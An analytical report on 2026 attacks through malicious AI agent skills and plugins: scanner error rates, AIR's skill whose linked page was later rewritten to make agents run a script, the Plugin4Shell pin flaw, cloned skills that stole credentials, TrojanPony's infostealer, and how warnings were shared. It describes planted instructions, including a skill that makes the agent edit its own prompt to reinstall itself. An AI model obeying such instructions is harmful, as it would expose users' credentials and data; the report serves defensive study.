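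This calculation assumes that error rates from a benchmark also hold in a registry, which is doubtful. SkillDetonate's 2% comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, which apparently used three versions of the same 50 harmless skills. Those skills may also have been unusually easy to identify as harmless. Cisco's scanner flagged 2% of them in their original form, but it flagged 10% of the popular ClawHub skills in MalSkillBench when using fixed rules alone, and 37% when using a language model. If SkillDetonate's real false-alarm rate were 10%, only about one alert in 35 would be correct.

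MalSkills flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its benchmark. In the survey of real registries by Wang and colleagues, it raised only 220 false alarms, or about 0.15% of the skills scanned. But the share of its alerts that were right fell from 95% in the benchmark to 65% in the survey, because malicious skills were much rarer in the registries. The number of malicious skills it missed in the survey is unknown.

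SkillSpector did worse outside the benchmark. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it wrongly blocked 7% to 22% of harmless skills, depending on its settings and language model. On ClawHub, it advises against installing 46% of the skills they checked. Few of these can be malicious if the surveys are even roughly right.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those that needed a closer look. ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers would mark, VirusTotal 25%, and the static scanner 22%. The reviewers would also have marked about a quarter of the skills that all three scanners had passed. They marked skills with privacy or financial risks that weren't necessarily malicious, so these figures don't measure how well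 the scanners detect malware. The sample was also narrow, because it came from 276 skills whose files hadn't changed since March.

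## A skill that passed review and could be changed afterwards

In June 2026, the security company AIR reported that it had got a harmless test skill past several scanners and onto about 26,000 agents. The skill's files contained nothing suspicious, but they sent the agent to a web page that AIR could rewrite at any time. Locking the skill to its approved version would not have stopped AIR from changing the page. In September, AIR disclosed that four major coding agents did not reliably enforce such locks.

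### The landing-page skill

AIR published its account on 22 June. According to The Hacker News, the skill was called "brand-landingpage" and was presented as a way to use Stitch, a Google design tool, to build a company's web page. AIR aimed it at people who don't program.

To make the skill look trustworthy, AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository that already offered 156 skills and had around 36,000 stars. The skill was accepted after a few days and appeared under the stars the repository already had. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

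The skill instructed the agent to install Stitch's software kit by following the documentation on an outside website. The site's address looked like Google's, but AIR owned it. At first the page showed the real Stitch documentation. AIR says every scanner it tried rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those that skills.sh uses. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that it instructed the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

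### What others could check

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares AIR's report with the public record on GitHub, which included the submission, the review and the skill file. The file was still public on 23 September, three months after AIR's report, and had no malicious line. It told the agent to treat the outside documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing, and not bother the user with technical details. The only thing wrong was the web address. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often.

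A reviewer who didn't already know Google's address could have looked up Stitch on Google's own site, so Hoppe goes too far in thinking that such a person had no chance of noticing. But the instruction was near the top of the file and the address was at the very bottom, so a reviewer could easily have approved both without connecting them.

GitHub's record therefore supports AIR's account of what the skill looked like and how it got into the repository. It doesn't show how many people used the skill. It also can't show when the page changed, because AIR made that change on its own website. The scanner results also come from AIR, but they are easy to believe because Trail of Bits had got past Cisco's scanner and the ones on skills.sh three weeks earlier, and a scanner that reads only the skill's files would have found nothing wrong.

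AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000. News reports such as Constantin (2026), *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, attribute it to the company, so they don't independently confirm it.

AIR counted agents through the email addresses that its script sent back, so an agent was "reached" only if it had read the skill, opened the changed page and run the script. That is much stronger evidence than a download count. But 26,000 agents are not necessarily 26,000 people, because one person may run several agents and other researchers may have tried the skill in a sandbox.

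In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* said the same experiment had "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The script collected only email addresses, but a criminal could have used the same opening to steal files or passwords.

### Time of check and time of use

Programmers have long called this kind of problem a gap between time of check and time of use. In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and an attacker swaps the file just before the program opens it. That gap usually lasts a fraction of a second, but the gap between a skill's review and its use can last for months.

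| Stage | The skill's files | The outside page |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners and the repository review the skill | Harmless | Real Stitch documentation |
| People install the skill | Unchanged | Real Stitch documentation |
| AIR edits its website | Unchanged | Instruction to run AIR's script |
| A user asks for a landing page | Unchanged | The agent reads the new instruction and obeys |

The scanners' verdict was arguably correct when they gave it. Running the skill in a sandbox then would probably have given the same verdict, because the agent would have found the real documentation. The skill's hash also stayed the same after the change, so looking it up in a database would still have returned the old result.

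According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because those pages can change after review.

Outside content can also turn bad when a skill's author meant no harm. Authors use made-up web addresses, called placeholder domains, as examples. The company Manifold Security found that some of the placeholder domains in 349 skills now redirected visitors to scams (Ahmed, 2026, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*). The same domains appeared in about 359,000 files on GitHub, so the problem is much wider than skills.

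### Which remedies would have worked

The Hacker News recommends that users "pin" skills, which means fixing them to an exact version. Git, the system GitHub is built on, identifies each saved version of a project (a commit) by a hash. A marketplace can list the hash of the version it reviewed, and the agent should then install only that version.

Pinning would have made no difference to AIR's skill, because the approved version already contained the link. Pinning helps more when someone takes over a repository and edits the skill itself. AIR says such takeovers affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents, although its September summary does not make clear whether criminals or researchers carried them out. Red Hat (2026), a software company, warned that reinstalling an unpinned Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. A malicious change there reaches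 everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

Signing proves who published a package and that nobody has altered it, but it has a similar limit. AIR could have signed its skill, and the signature would have stayed valid after the page changed. A signature could have stopped the attack only if the agent had required one from Google on the software it was about to install. Few users would accept a rule that strict for all software, because it would block a lot of legitimate software from small developers. Signing does help against a stolen GitHub account, as long as the thief doesn't get the publisher's signing key.

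Bundling, where the registry requires every instruction to be inside the skill's folder, would have worked better. AIR would have had to include the documentation and publish a new version to change it, and the registry could have scanned that version. Pinning would then also be more useful, because the pinned version would contain everything the agent was supposed to follow.

Bundled documentation goes out of date, so honest authors have a good reason to link to it instead. The software it describes must also be either downloaded or bundled, and bundling all of it would make packages much larger and harder to scan. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes Agent Plugins 1.0, a specification that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and others published in August for packaging skills and tool-server settings together. A common format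 doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a skill in such a package could still tell the agent to read a web page.

Re-scanning could have detected the change only if the scanner had opened the link. ClawHub's daily scans would have found the same files every day. A scanner that fetched the page again after AIR changed it could have detected the new instruction, but any agent that opened the changed page before then would already have run the script. A website can also show scanners a harmless page and everyone else a harmful one. The scam redirects that Ahmed describes, which the researchers observed on Macs, were cloaked this way.

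The last remedy is to limit which addresses an agent can contact while it works. An agent that could reach only Google's real Stitch site could not have opened AIR's page. This protection depends on who writes the list of allowed addresses. If the skill's author supplies it, the false address will be on it, and a marketer asked to approve a site with "stitch" in its name will probably do so.

Even an imperfect list can reduce the harm, particularly if the agent also runs in a sandbox without access to private files. Red Hat notes that Claude Code plugins don't run in one.

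Relying on the agent to notice a problem would be unwise. Daniel Vaughan cites a study of 2,826 harmful skill files in which attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code. Those attacks were in the skill files themselves, so the rates may differ for instructions on an outside page.

For AIR's skill, the best combination would have been bundled instructions, a pin on the reviewed package, and a short list of permitted addresses. That still assumes the agent installs the pinned version.

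### Plugin4Shell: pins that agents did not verify

On 17 September, AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in how the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed pinned plugins. The agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make an agent install different code and still report that it had installed the pinned version.

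This attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and the user made no mistake. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that the attacker could be the plugin's author, someone who had stolen the author's account, or a new owner of the repository. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin installed months earlier could turn malicious without any action by the user.

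*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code that makes the agent compare the fetched plugin with the pin and stop if they don't match.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. Digital Matters checked their public pages on 27 September and found very different responses:

| Agent | Company's response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes didn't mention it | 2.1.179 |
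| Codex | OpenAI listed the new check in its public change log, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found | None |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the program, which it was retiring | None planned |

Google had moved its consumer users from Gemini CLI to a newer program, Antigravity CLI, in June. Retiring a program is a reasonable way to deal with an old flaw if everyone stops using it, but anyone still using Gemini CLI remains exposed to the flaw.

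Anthropic was the quickest to fix the problem, but the fix was less useful because the company didn't announce it. The release notes for version 2.1.179 had nine entries, on matters such as scrolling and dropped connections, and none mentioned the fix. A company that reads the notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly. Digital Matters also found no advisory from any of the four companies and no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. Security teams use these numbers to find which of their machines need an update, and without one they had to rely on AIR's blog post or the news.

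AIR says that no marketplace could fully prevent the attack, because the agent decides what a pin refers to. A marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude other sites that the agents support and would not protect Gemini CLI. This is a good argument for fixing the agents, but AIR also says in the same post that companies using its own marketplace and filter were not affected. Both statements could be true if AIR's products supply their own copies of plugins or check them on arrival, but that would mean there were ways to protect users without waiting for a fix to the agents.

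Some of AIR's other claims are exaggerated. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although an advisory for the flaw in OpenClaw's skill installer was already public. AIR also wrote "millions of agents affected" in its headline, but this refers to the number of vulnerable agents, not the number of break-ins.

Pinning is still useful despite Plugin4Shell. Once an agent verifies what it has received, a pin protects users from later changes to the plugin's files, but not from changes to a page that those files tell the agent to read.

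### Whether the live test was responsible

AIR had some good reasons to test its skill on the public. Trail of Bits had already shown that scanners could be fooled, but a laboratory test could not show whether a busy repository would accept such a skill, or whether people would install it after seeing an advertisement. AIR also limited its script to collecting email addresses.

The people who installed the skill had not agreed to be in an experiment. AIR ran a program on their machines and collected personal data, including, by its own account, from corporate users. It also misled the volunteers or staff who reviewed the submission. A few dozen agents would have been enough to show that the method worked. Jamieson O'Reilly made a similar point about ClawHub in January with a test skill that only displayed a message.

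Reporting a large number was also good publicity for AIR. The Hacker News notes that AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace and promoted it at the end of its report. In September, the company announced $50 million in funding and a firewall that checks skills and plugins (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). AIR's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its figures, but it doesn't undermine the method, which others had demonstrated independently.

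AIR handled Plugin4Shell more responsibly. It gave the four companies about three months to respond before it published, although Copilot users still had no fix when it did.

The landing-page skill should not have stayed public after the experiment. Anyone who installed the copy that Hoppe found in September had to trust whoever controlled the website it linked to. If AIR lets the address expire, a criminal could register it and write new instructions for every agent that still has the skill.

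## TrojanPony and other malicious copies of popular skills

AIR attracted users to its landing-page skill with another repository's stars and an Instagram advertisement. An attacker can also copy a skill that people already trust and wait for them to choose the copy by mistake. Researchers reported two large campaigns of this kind in the second half of 2026. In one, copies on skills.sh were harmless at first but later began stealing passwords and keys. In the other, called TrojanPony, "improved" versions of well-known coding skills installed a Windows infostealer, and hundreds of copies stayed online after the attacker's account was gone.

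### Clones that turned harmful later

Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for agents, announced its research on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how the campaign worked. Attackers cloned existing skills and published them on skills.sh under names easily mistaken for the originals. Once the clones had many downloads, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect login keys, cloud and database passwords and access tokens, and send them to the attackers along with details of the machine.

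Unlike AIR, which had changed only a web page, these attackers changed the skills themselves, so a properly enforced pin would have protected the clones' early users.

The researchers also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills. According to Zenity, more than 30% of the dangerous ones used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run malware. One skill uninstalled Claude's own tool for creating skills and took its place without telling the user. Another contained instructions for the agent to install an unverified Python package, which led the researchers to hundreds of similar package names that someone had reserved but left empty. Whoever holds those names can still add malware to them after the skill is removed.

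### What 1.7 million downloads can show

One family of cloned skills had more than 1.7 million installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* stresses that this figure counts downloads, not victims, and Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed.

The number of victims is probably much lower than the total number of installs. The total covers a family of skills, so someone who installed ten of them would be counted ten times. A developer who sets up a fresh machine or sandbox every day may install the same skill each time. Many of the installs also came before the attackers added the harmful instructions, and those early users were at risk only if their copies later updated.

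Some of the installs may be fake. Silverfort had already shown how easily someone could inflate download counts on ClawHub, and criminals inflate them in other marketplaces too. Koi's *When Both Marketplaces Fall* describes malicious extensions for code editors with 2.7 million downloads in one marketplace and over 200,000 in another. Koi thinks many of these downloads were artificial but a significant portion were real. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* describes a campaign with inflated stars, forks, ratings and downloads, probably from networks of fake accounts. Some of the campaign's malware also received "safe" comments on VirusTotal.

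The 1.7 million figure is better evidence of how prominent the clones became. A high count attracts more users even if part of it is fake, as O'Reilly's test skill had shown in January. Zenity reports that another malicious skill, possibly from the same family, had more than 250,000 installs and reached the top 150 of a leading registry before anyone detected it. Popular skills had looked fairly safe in Snyk's February scan, but by August popularity was a much weaker sign of safety.

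### AI Total

Zenity found these skills with AI Total, a service that it has opened to everyone free of charge. It uses dynamic analysis:

1. A user submits a skill.
2. An agent runs the skill in a sandbox that contains bait, such as fake passwords and sensitive-looking files.
3. The service records which sites the skill contacts, which packages it installs, which files it touches and what the agent does on its behalf.
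4. It bases its verdict on the difference between what the skill claims to do and what it did.

Academic researchers had already built systems like this, but a developer checking one skill before installing it is unlikely to set up a research prototype. Zenity's *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else* reports that the company ran thousands of public skills this way and found that some leaked data and some ran code from servers that no longer exist. Zenity adds that the tools people rely on had flagged none of this, but those tools are made by its competitors, so the claim deserves some caution.

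AI Total would probably have passed the skills.sh clones in their first weeks, because they were harmless then. Windows malware like TrojanPony's would show up only if the sandbox ran Windows.

### How TrojanPony infected Windows computers

AIR disclosed TrojanPony on 26 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker had been publishing fake copies of popular skills and plugins on GitHub since July, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills, all made for coding agents such as Claude Code. The copies did everything the originals did, so a user who tried one had little reason to be suspicious. The originals were safe.

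The infection had five steps:

1. The user installed or used the skill, which started a program from the skill's own folder. The ponytail copy did this during installation, and the agents-council copy did it every time the agent called the council.
2. The program was the genuine updater for Notepad++, a popular text editor, under a different name. It still had its developer's valid digital signature.
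3. The updater loaded a library, a file of code that it needs to run, from the same folder. The attacker had put a malicious library there under the expected name.
4. The library made Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, ignore certain folders. It then unpacked the MopsStealer trojan and ran it.
5. MopsStealer posed as a Windows component, scheduled itself to survive restarts, and downloaded further parts, including one that stole credentials.

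Security researchers call the third step DLL side-loading, after the Windows name for such libraries. The updater's signature was valid because nobody had altered the program, but the signature didn't cover the library next to it. A check that trusts signed programs would therefore have approved the updater, which was the only program that the skill started directly.

MopsStealer also takes data that belongs to agents. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers stockpiled hundreds of GitHub accounts for months before flooding the site* that it takes the entire Claude, Codex and Gemini folders from a user's profile, along with browser data, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. By contrast, the version of AMOS that Trend Micro tested in February ignored the files where people keep their keys for language models.

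### The 487 repositories

AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware on 26 November. The Chinese news report *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (IT之家, 2026) breaks down this figure.

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Hijacked repositories of a real developer | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

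A fork is a copy of a repository under another GitHub account, so the 413 forks are copies of a much smaller number of skills. The other 74 repositories date from November, when the attacker began using the same malware with lures other than fake skills. Fifty of the 51 game repositories were forks made by bots.

Trade reports such as *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) repeat AIR's figure of 487, so they don't confirm it independently. But AIR counted public repositories, which makes the figure easier to check than its earlier count of 26,000 agents.

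The 20 hijacked repositories all belonged to one developer, and one of them, learning-cmake, had 3,300 stars. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token, a key that lets a program act for an account, to add the malware. The attacker also added an automated job that sent the projects' stored passwords and keys to a Telegram chat. It is unclear whether MopsStealer had stolen the token, but stolen tokens let the attacker turn each victim's projects into new lures.

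ThreatRoundup and Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, both give the usual advice to install skills only from the original author's repository. This would have protected people from the fake copies of ponytail, but not anyone who downloaded from the hijacked repositories, because those did belong to the original author.

Star counts were also unreliable. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and AIR suspects that the attacker inflated the number.

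### A larger campaign with the same stealer

Socket, a company that looks for malware in software packages, found far more repositories with the same infostealer. Baskin (2026) published the results on 7 December in *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*. The lures were mostly game cheats and cracked software, with some AI tools and trading bots.

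The attackers had created most of the accounts between June and September and left them unused for about two months. About 95% of the repositories then appeared within 22 hours on 24 and 25 November. A script made the copies, at one point producing 162 in a minute, and the accounts copied one another's repositories more than 3,400 times. Markovic reports at least 2,446 downloads, but this figure does not show how many computers were infected.

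The same people may have run both campaigns, since the stealer is the same and both were active in late November. But criminals often sell or rent malware to each other, and the infection worked differently, with a custom installer in place of the Notepad++ updater. Some repositories may be in both counts, so adding 3,500 to 487 could overstate the total.

By the time Socket finished counting, GitHub had taken down 112 repositories, about 3% of the total, and more than 150 accounts, but thousands of copies were still online. A script that makes 162 copies in a minute can outpace reviewers who handle reports one at a time.

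### Three passes on skills.sh

skills.sh still listed the fake ponytail on 29 November, three days after AIR's report. Zahn found that the page showed passes from three security scanners: Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk.

Scanners may have missed the malicious copy for several reasons. It kept the original's functions, so most of what a scanner read was probably harmless. The program it started was genuine and signed. According to IT之家, nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so looking up their hashes there would have found nothing. Trail of Bits had also shown in June that standard tricks could get past the scanners on skills.sh, usually in less than an hour.

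Passing three scanners is little more reassuring than passing one if all three miss the same threats. Socket's scanner passed the skill, and within two weeks a Socket researcher had published a long analysis of the same infostealer, MopsStealer. But on 29 November, the page on skills.sh still listed the skill as having passed.

A much simpler check might have worked. ThreatRoundup advises users to treat a Windows program or library in a skill as a warning sign. Most skills consist of text and scripts, so a registry could hold the few that include such files for human review. This would delay some honest authors, but it wouldn't require the scanner to recognise the malware.

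### Why deleting the account was not enough

The account that first published the fake skills no longer existed when AIR reported the campaign. On GitHub, forks of a public repository stay online when the original disappears, so each of the 413 forks had to be removed separately. Some of their owners may have been honest developers who copied a skill they liked, which makes it harder to justify banning every account.

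The skills.sh listing was also still up after the account was gone, and it still showed a command for installing the skill. That command probably no longer worked, because skills.sh fetches skills from GitHub, but the three passes could still reassure someone who found a fork under the same name.

GitHub couldn't simply delete the 20 hijacked repositories, because they contained a real developer's work. In such a case the owner has to cancel the stolen token, undo the attacker's changes and replace every password and key stored in the projects.

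Taking a malicious skill offline does not delete it from computers that already have it. After Zenity's report, Vercel removed the reported skills from skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also removed them. People who had installed them still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar. Manual deletion may also fail, because one skill in Zenity's study told the agent to change its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if it was deleted. With TrojanPony, deleting the skill leaves MopsStealer running. AIR advises victims to wipe the computer, reinstall Windows, and change every password and token from a clean device.

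A different attacker may also have copied the same skill. mrveiss, who develops an agent platform, describes such a case in *The one you reported is gone. This one is still up*. On 17 August, mrveiss reported to GitHub a malicious copy of book-to-skill, a popular tool that turns PDF books into skills for Claude. GitHub removed the copy and its account six days later. On 29 August, mrveiss found another malicious copy from someone else. It had been online since 30 July, so it was already there when GitHub dealt with the report, and it was still up in mid-September.

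mrveiss also explains why outsiders struggle to find such copies. GitHub has no public search by file hash, doesn't index the contents of ZIP archives, and had not indexed the attacker's new account at all. A security company can publish the hash of a malicious file, but its readers can't use that hash to find the other copies on GitHub.

### Who held which evidence

By the end of November, several organisations each had part of what was needed to stop TrojanPony.

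| Holder | What it had | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The repositories, the forks and the account records | Remove copies and cancel stolen tokens |
| skills.sh | A listing and three audit results | Remove the listing and warn visitors |
| abuse.ch, a project that tracks malware | A record of the trojan under the name MopsStealer | Help others recognise it |
| Microsoft Defender | A detection for the malicious file | Alert users whose computers had it |
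| VirusTotal | No copy of the malicious files | Nothing until someone submitted them |
| AIR | The links between the skills, the malware and the hijacked repositories | Tell the others |

Zahn reported on 29 November that Microsoft Defender could detect the infection but that the copies were still online on GitHub, which Microsoft also owns, so two parts of one company had not acted quickly on the same evidence. The skills.sh listing suggests the same problem between companies. Either nobody had told Vercel that the account was gone, or Vercel had not yet acted on it.

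Zenity's case went better because Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills after Zenity's researchers disclosed them. The removals depended on the researchers contacting the right companies, and covered only the skills they had identified.

A useful warning about a copied skill would include the hash of the malicious library and the name and real author of the original skill, as well as the repository's address. GitHub could use the hash to find exact copies of the library, including those in forks, which outsiders can't do because they can't search GitHub's files by hash. A host needs the original's name and author to find copies that contain different malware, such as the other fake book-to-skill. mrveiss found the copy by comparing every repository called book-to-skill with the genuine one, including 90 that turned out to be harmless. GitHub could automate that comparison for the most popular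 skills.

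## How warnings about malicious skills passed between countries

Warnings about malicious OpenClaw skills spread between countries within days in February 2026, mainly through company blogs and news sites. Most no longer included their hashes and server addresses by the time a public body repeated them. Security companies exchanged more detail among themselves, but they used different names for the same attacks and different kinds of hash. The standard formats for sharing threat intelligence work well for a skill's files and servers, but badly for the instructions the skill gives an agent and anything it leaves in the agent's memory.

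### The first week

Koi disclosed ClawHavoc on 1 February. The next day Google's VirusTotal published hashes for the "Yahoo Finance" package, the Windows program that the skill told people to install, and the Mac infostealer. Companies could load all three hashes into their security software to search their computers. By 4 February SOC Prime, a company that sells detection rules, had an entry about VirusTotal's post. VirusTotal had also offered to help OpenClaw check skills before publication, and OpenClaw announced their partnership on 7 February.

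ThaiCERT warned Thai users on the same day, in a summary of an article from the American news site BleepingComputer. The summary gave sensible advice, such as running OpenClaw in a virtual machine and restricting its permissions, but no hashes, addresses or account names. The most useful search term it included was "AuthTool", the name of the fake program. ThaiCERT also called the Mac malware NovaStealer, which was OpenSourceMalware's first guess, although VirusTotal had identified it as AMOS two days earlier.

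Two warnings came out in China on 5 February. The official one, from the industry ministry's vulnerability database, was about the agent program OpenClaw itself, not malicious skills. It flagged "relatively high security risks" in certain versions, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI.

The other came from Antiy CERT, which belongs to a private company. It listed 15 file hashes, five internet addresses, a domain and a GitHub account. It also listed the web pages of 60 malicious skills that were still online so that administrators could block them. This was probably the most useful of that first week's warnings for someone with a network to check. The report credited Koi with discovering the campaign and also cited Snyk. It was available in English through an AI translation.

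The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its 7 February entry, *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform*, has an AI-generated summary that mentions VirusTotal but contains no indicators. The entry explains that the case counts as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already happened. This helps people who count AI harms, but a security team could not act on it.

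Austria's CERT also relied on the press. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), its daily summary for 9 February, listed a German news article about OpenClaw's partnership with VirusTotal.

CERT-EU, which protects the European Union's own institutions, covered the ClawHavoc campaign on 2 March in its *Cyber Brief (February 2026)* (2026). The brief drew on 303 public reports and gave ClawHavoc one paragraph, with Koi's count of 341 skills and a link to Koi's report. The paragraph included no indicators to search for, so readers had to follow the link to get them.

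### A Chinese warning reaches Thailand

CNCERT, China's national CERT, issued an alert about OpenClaw on 10 March. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the alert criticised the agent's weak default settings and listed malicious plugins among the dangers. According to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026), the alert mentioned several plugins that could steal keys, install backdoors and add a computer to a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls. It isn't clear whether CNCERT found these plugins itself or read about them in reports like Koi's.

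ThaiCERT passed on this Chinese warning six days later, citing The Hacker News, an English-language news site, as its source. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) is mostly about prompt injection through web pages. In one version of the attack, an agent writes a link that contains stolen data, and a chat program sends the data out when it generates a preview of the link, even if nobody clicks it. ThaiCERT advised people to install add-ons only from trusted sources and to turn off automatic updates for them.

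Neither ThaiCERT's notice nor the account in AI Safety in China names any of the malicious plugins, so readers in Thailand could not use either source to check whether they had installed one.

The advice reached many people in China. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the alert more than 100,000 times. A week after the alert, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's mascot, and the phrase drew over a million views on the social network RedNote. The manual warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. Few of those readers would have known how to use a file hash, so plain advice was probably the right choice.

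On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China published guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud companies and developers, CGTN reports. It advised ordinary users to keep OpenClaw off their everyday work computers, run it without administrator rights and keep private data away from it. It advised cloud companies to strengthen their servers and their defences against supply-chain attacks. China's main standards body for AI later drafted a guide that covers every stage of using the agent, including how to uninstall it.

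### General guidance in May and a skill named in June

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) summarises the main recommendations: limit what agents can access, use several layers of defence, model likely threats and keep monitoring. The summary doesn't mention OpenClaw or malicious skills. Following the advice would limit the damage from a malicious skill but wouldn't help an organisation find one.

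CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (May 2026)* (2026), dated 2 June, was more specific. It described an OpenClaw skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running harmful installation steps. It named the malware as GhostLoader and Remcos RAT, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and linked to the original research, but gave no hashes or addresses. Researchers had reported the skill on 6 May, so readers who relied on the monthly brief learned of it almost four weeks later.

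Ou and colleagues, a research group in Singapore, then cited the brief as evidence of real attacks. In the same paper, they cite Cisco for the claim that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills on ClawHub, "roughly 20% of the registry". Koi's count of 824 in mid-February was less than 8% of the registry at that time. The 20% figure may come from dividing the count by an earlier, smaller size of the registry.

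The table shows what each warning offered. "None reported" means that English-language accounts of a Chinese notice mention no indicators.

| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Subject | Indicators to load | Foreign work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | VirusTotal | Malicious skills | Hashes | None, own analysis |
| 4 February | ThaiCERT | Malicious skills | None | BleepingComputer |
| 5 February | China's vulnerability database | Versions of OpenClaw | None reported | Unclear |
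| 5 February | Antiy CERT | Malicious skills | Hashes, addresses, accounts | Koi and Snyk |
| 7 February | OECD | Malicious skills | None | VirusTotal |
| 2 March | CERT-EU | Malicious skills, among other news | None, but a link | Koi |
| 10 March | CNCERT | OpenClaw, including plugins | None reported | Unclear |
| 16 March | ThaiCERT | CNCERT's alert | None | CNCERT, through The Hacker News |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China | Safe use of OpenClaw | None reported | Unclear |
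| 1 May | CISA and partners | Agents in general | None | Joint work by five countries |
| 2 June | CERT-EU | "DeepSeek-Claw", among other news | None, but a link | Unnamed researchers |

Only the two companies published indicators that a defender could load directly. CERTs also exchange information privately, so the public notices may make official sharing look worse than it was.

Shared indicators aren't always useful, either. In February, the security company GreyNoise studied attacks on a flaw in Ivanti's software for managing phones. According to CERT-EU, 83% of the attacks came from one IP address that was missing from most shared lists, while many of the indicators on those lists related to other software.

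The published indicators for ClawHavoc, though, were good. Antiy CERT's 5 February list and Unit 42's June list both include the address of the attackers' main server. A company that blocked the address in February would have stopped OmniCog from fetching its infostealer in May, which general advice to be careful with skills wouldn't reliably have done.

### Private routes

VirusTotal is the widest of the private routes. Anyone can submit a file, and paying customers can search what others have submitted. The service added a search for OpenClaw skill packages in February, according to its release notes. Customers can also write detection rules, and the service alerts them when a new submission matches.

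VirusTotal already connects American and Chinese companies. When Antiy CERT analysed the Mac malware, it looked up VirusTotal's record and found that the file was first uploaded on 3 February and that 26 of 65 antivirus engines recognised it. The Chinese company Tencent also contributes results through HABO, one of several sandboxes that supply VirusTotal with reports on what files do, and neither Antiy nor Tencent needed an agreement between governments to share information this way.

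The collection has gaps because somebody has to submit a file before anyone else can find it. Nobody had submitted TrojanPony's malicious files when AIR reported that campaign. A tool that VirusTotal (2026) described in June automatically submits unknown programs from machines that run agents, but it never uploads scripts or text files. This protects people's private documents and code, but it also means the tool won't submit a SKILL.md file, which often contains the harmful part of a malicious skill.

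Security companies also share findings through a more selective group, the Cyber Threat Alliance. Palo Alto Networks gave the other members Unit 42's results on the five ClawHub skills, which they could then use to add protection to their own products. Their customers benefit without having to read a report. Companies outside the alliance had the public list of ten addresses and links, six hashes and nine skills. The publishers' account names are redacted, which makes it harder to find other skills from the same accounts.

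MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that gives every common attack technique a number, and ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Antiy CERT labelled ClawHavoc with the ATT&CK number for supply-chain compromise. Defenders can look up that number whatever language they speak, but it covers a very broad category that would include a poisoned npm package as well as a malicious skill.

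OWASP's *AI Agent Skill Threat Intelligence* needs to be read with more care. It is labelled as updated daily, but its last update is dated 22 March and it still contains template placeholder text. It names attacker groups such as "DarkClaw" without a source. It also reports that 1,567 of 4,247 skills, or 37%, were malicious. Snyk had found the same percentage of skills with any kind of security flaw, so the OWASP count may again confuse flawed skills with malicious ones. These figures should not be used in threat intelligence.

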